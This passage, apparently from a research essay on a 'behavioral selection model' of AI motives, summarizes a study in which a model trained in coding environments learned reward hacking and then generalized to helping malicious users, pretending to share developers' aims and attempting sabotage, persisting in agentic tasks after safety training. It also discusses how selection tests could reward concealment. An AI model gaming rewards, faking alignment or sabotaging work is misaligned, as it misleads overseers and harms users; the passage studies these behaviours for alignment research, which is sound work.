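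MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) gave a model information about reward hacking, then trained it in coding environments that Anthropic uses in practice. The model learned to cheat and also began to cooperate with malicious users, pretend to share its developers' aims, and attempt sabotage. These other behaviours appeared outside the coding tasks that training rewarded, so hitchhiking is a poor explanation. They look more like a correlated response, in which cheating and other misconduct depend on some of the same parameters. Later safety training on chat-style prompts made the model behave well in similar conversations, but the misconduct persisted in tasks where it acted as an agent, a pattern that a collection of narrow motives would produce.

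### Objections to the behavioral selection model

Critics can object that the order of training matters too much for such a framework to work. A system that is caught cheating early may never try it again, even if a subtler method would later earn more reward. Supporters accept that the framework would be of little use if most motives formed this way. One reader of the perfect-labels experiment proposed testing this by following the training with ordinary reinforcement learning that always removes cheating answers. If the cheating disappears, early training matters less than continued selection.

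Another objection is that real training stops far short of the optimum. Many models finish training without ever trying the kinds of cheating that would have received the most reward. The reply is that reward is only one influence and that priors matter more when training is short. This is reasonable, but it makes the framework harder to refute, because a suitable prior can explain almost any result.

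The framework is easier to test when it predicts different choices for two motives. Developers could tell a system that they will use its response to decide whether to release it, then credibly offer it high reward for doing something harmful. A system motivated by reward should accept, while one motivated to remain in use should refuse. But a system with the intended motive could also refuse. If developers release only the systems that refuse, they may select for concealment along with good behaviour.
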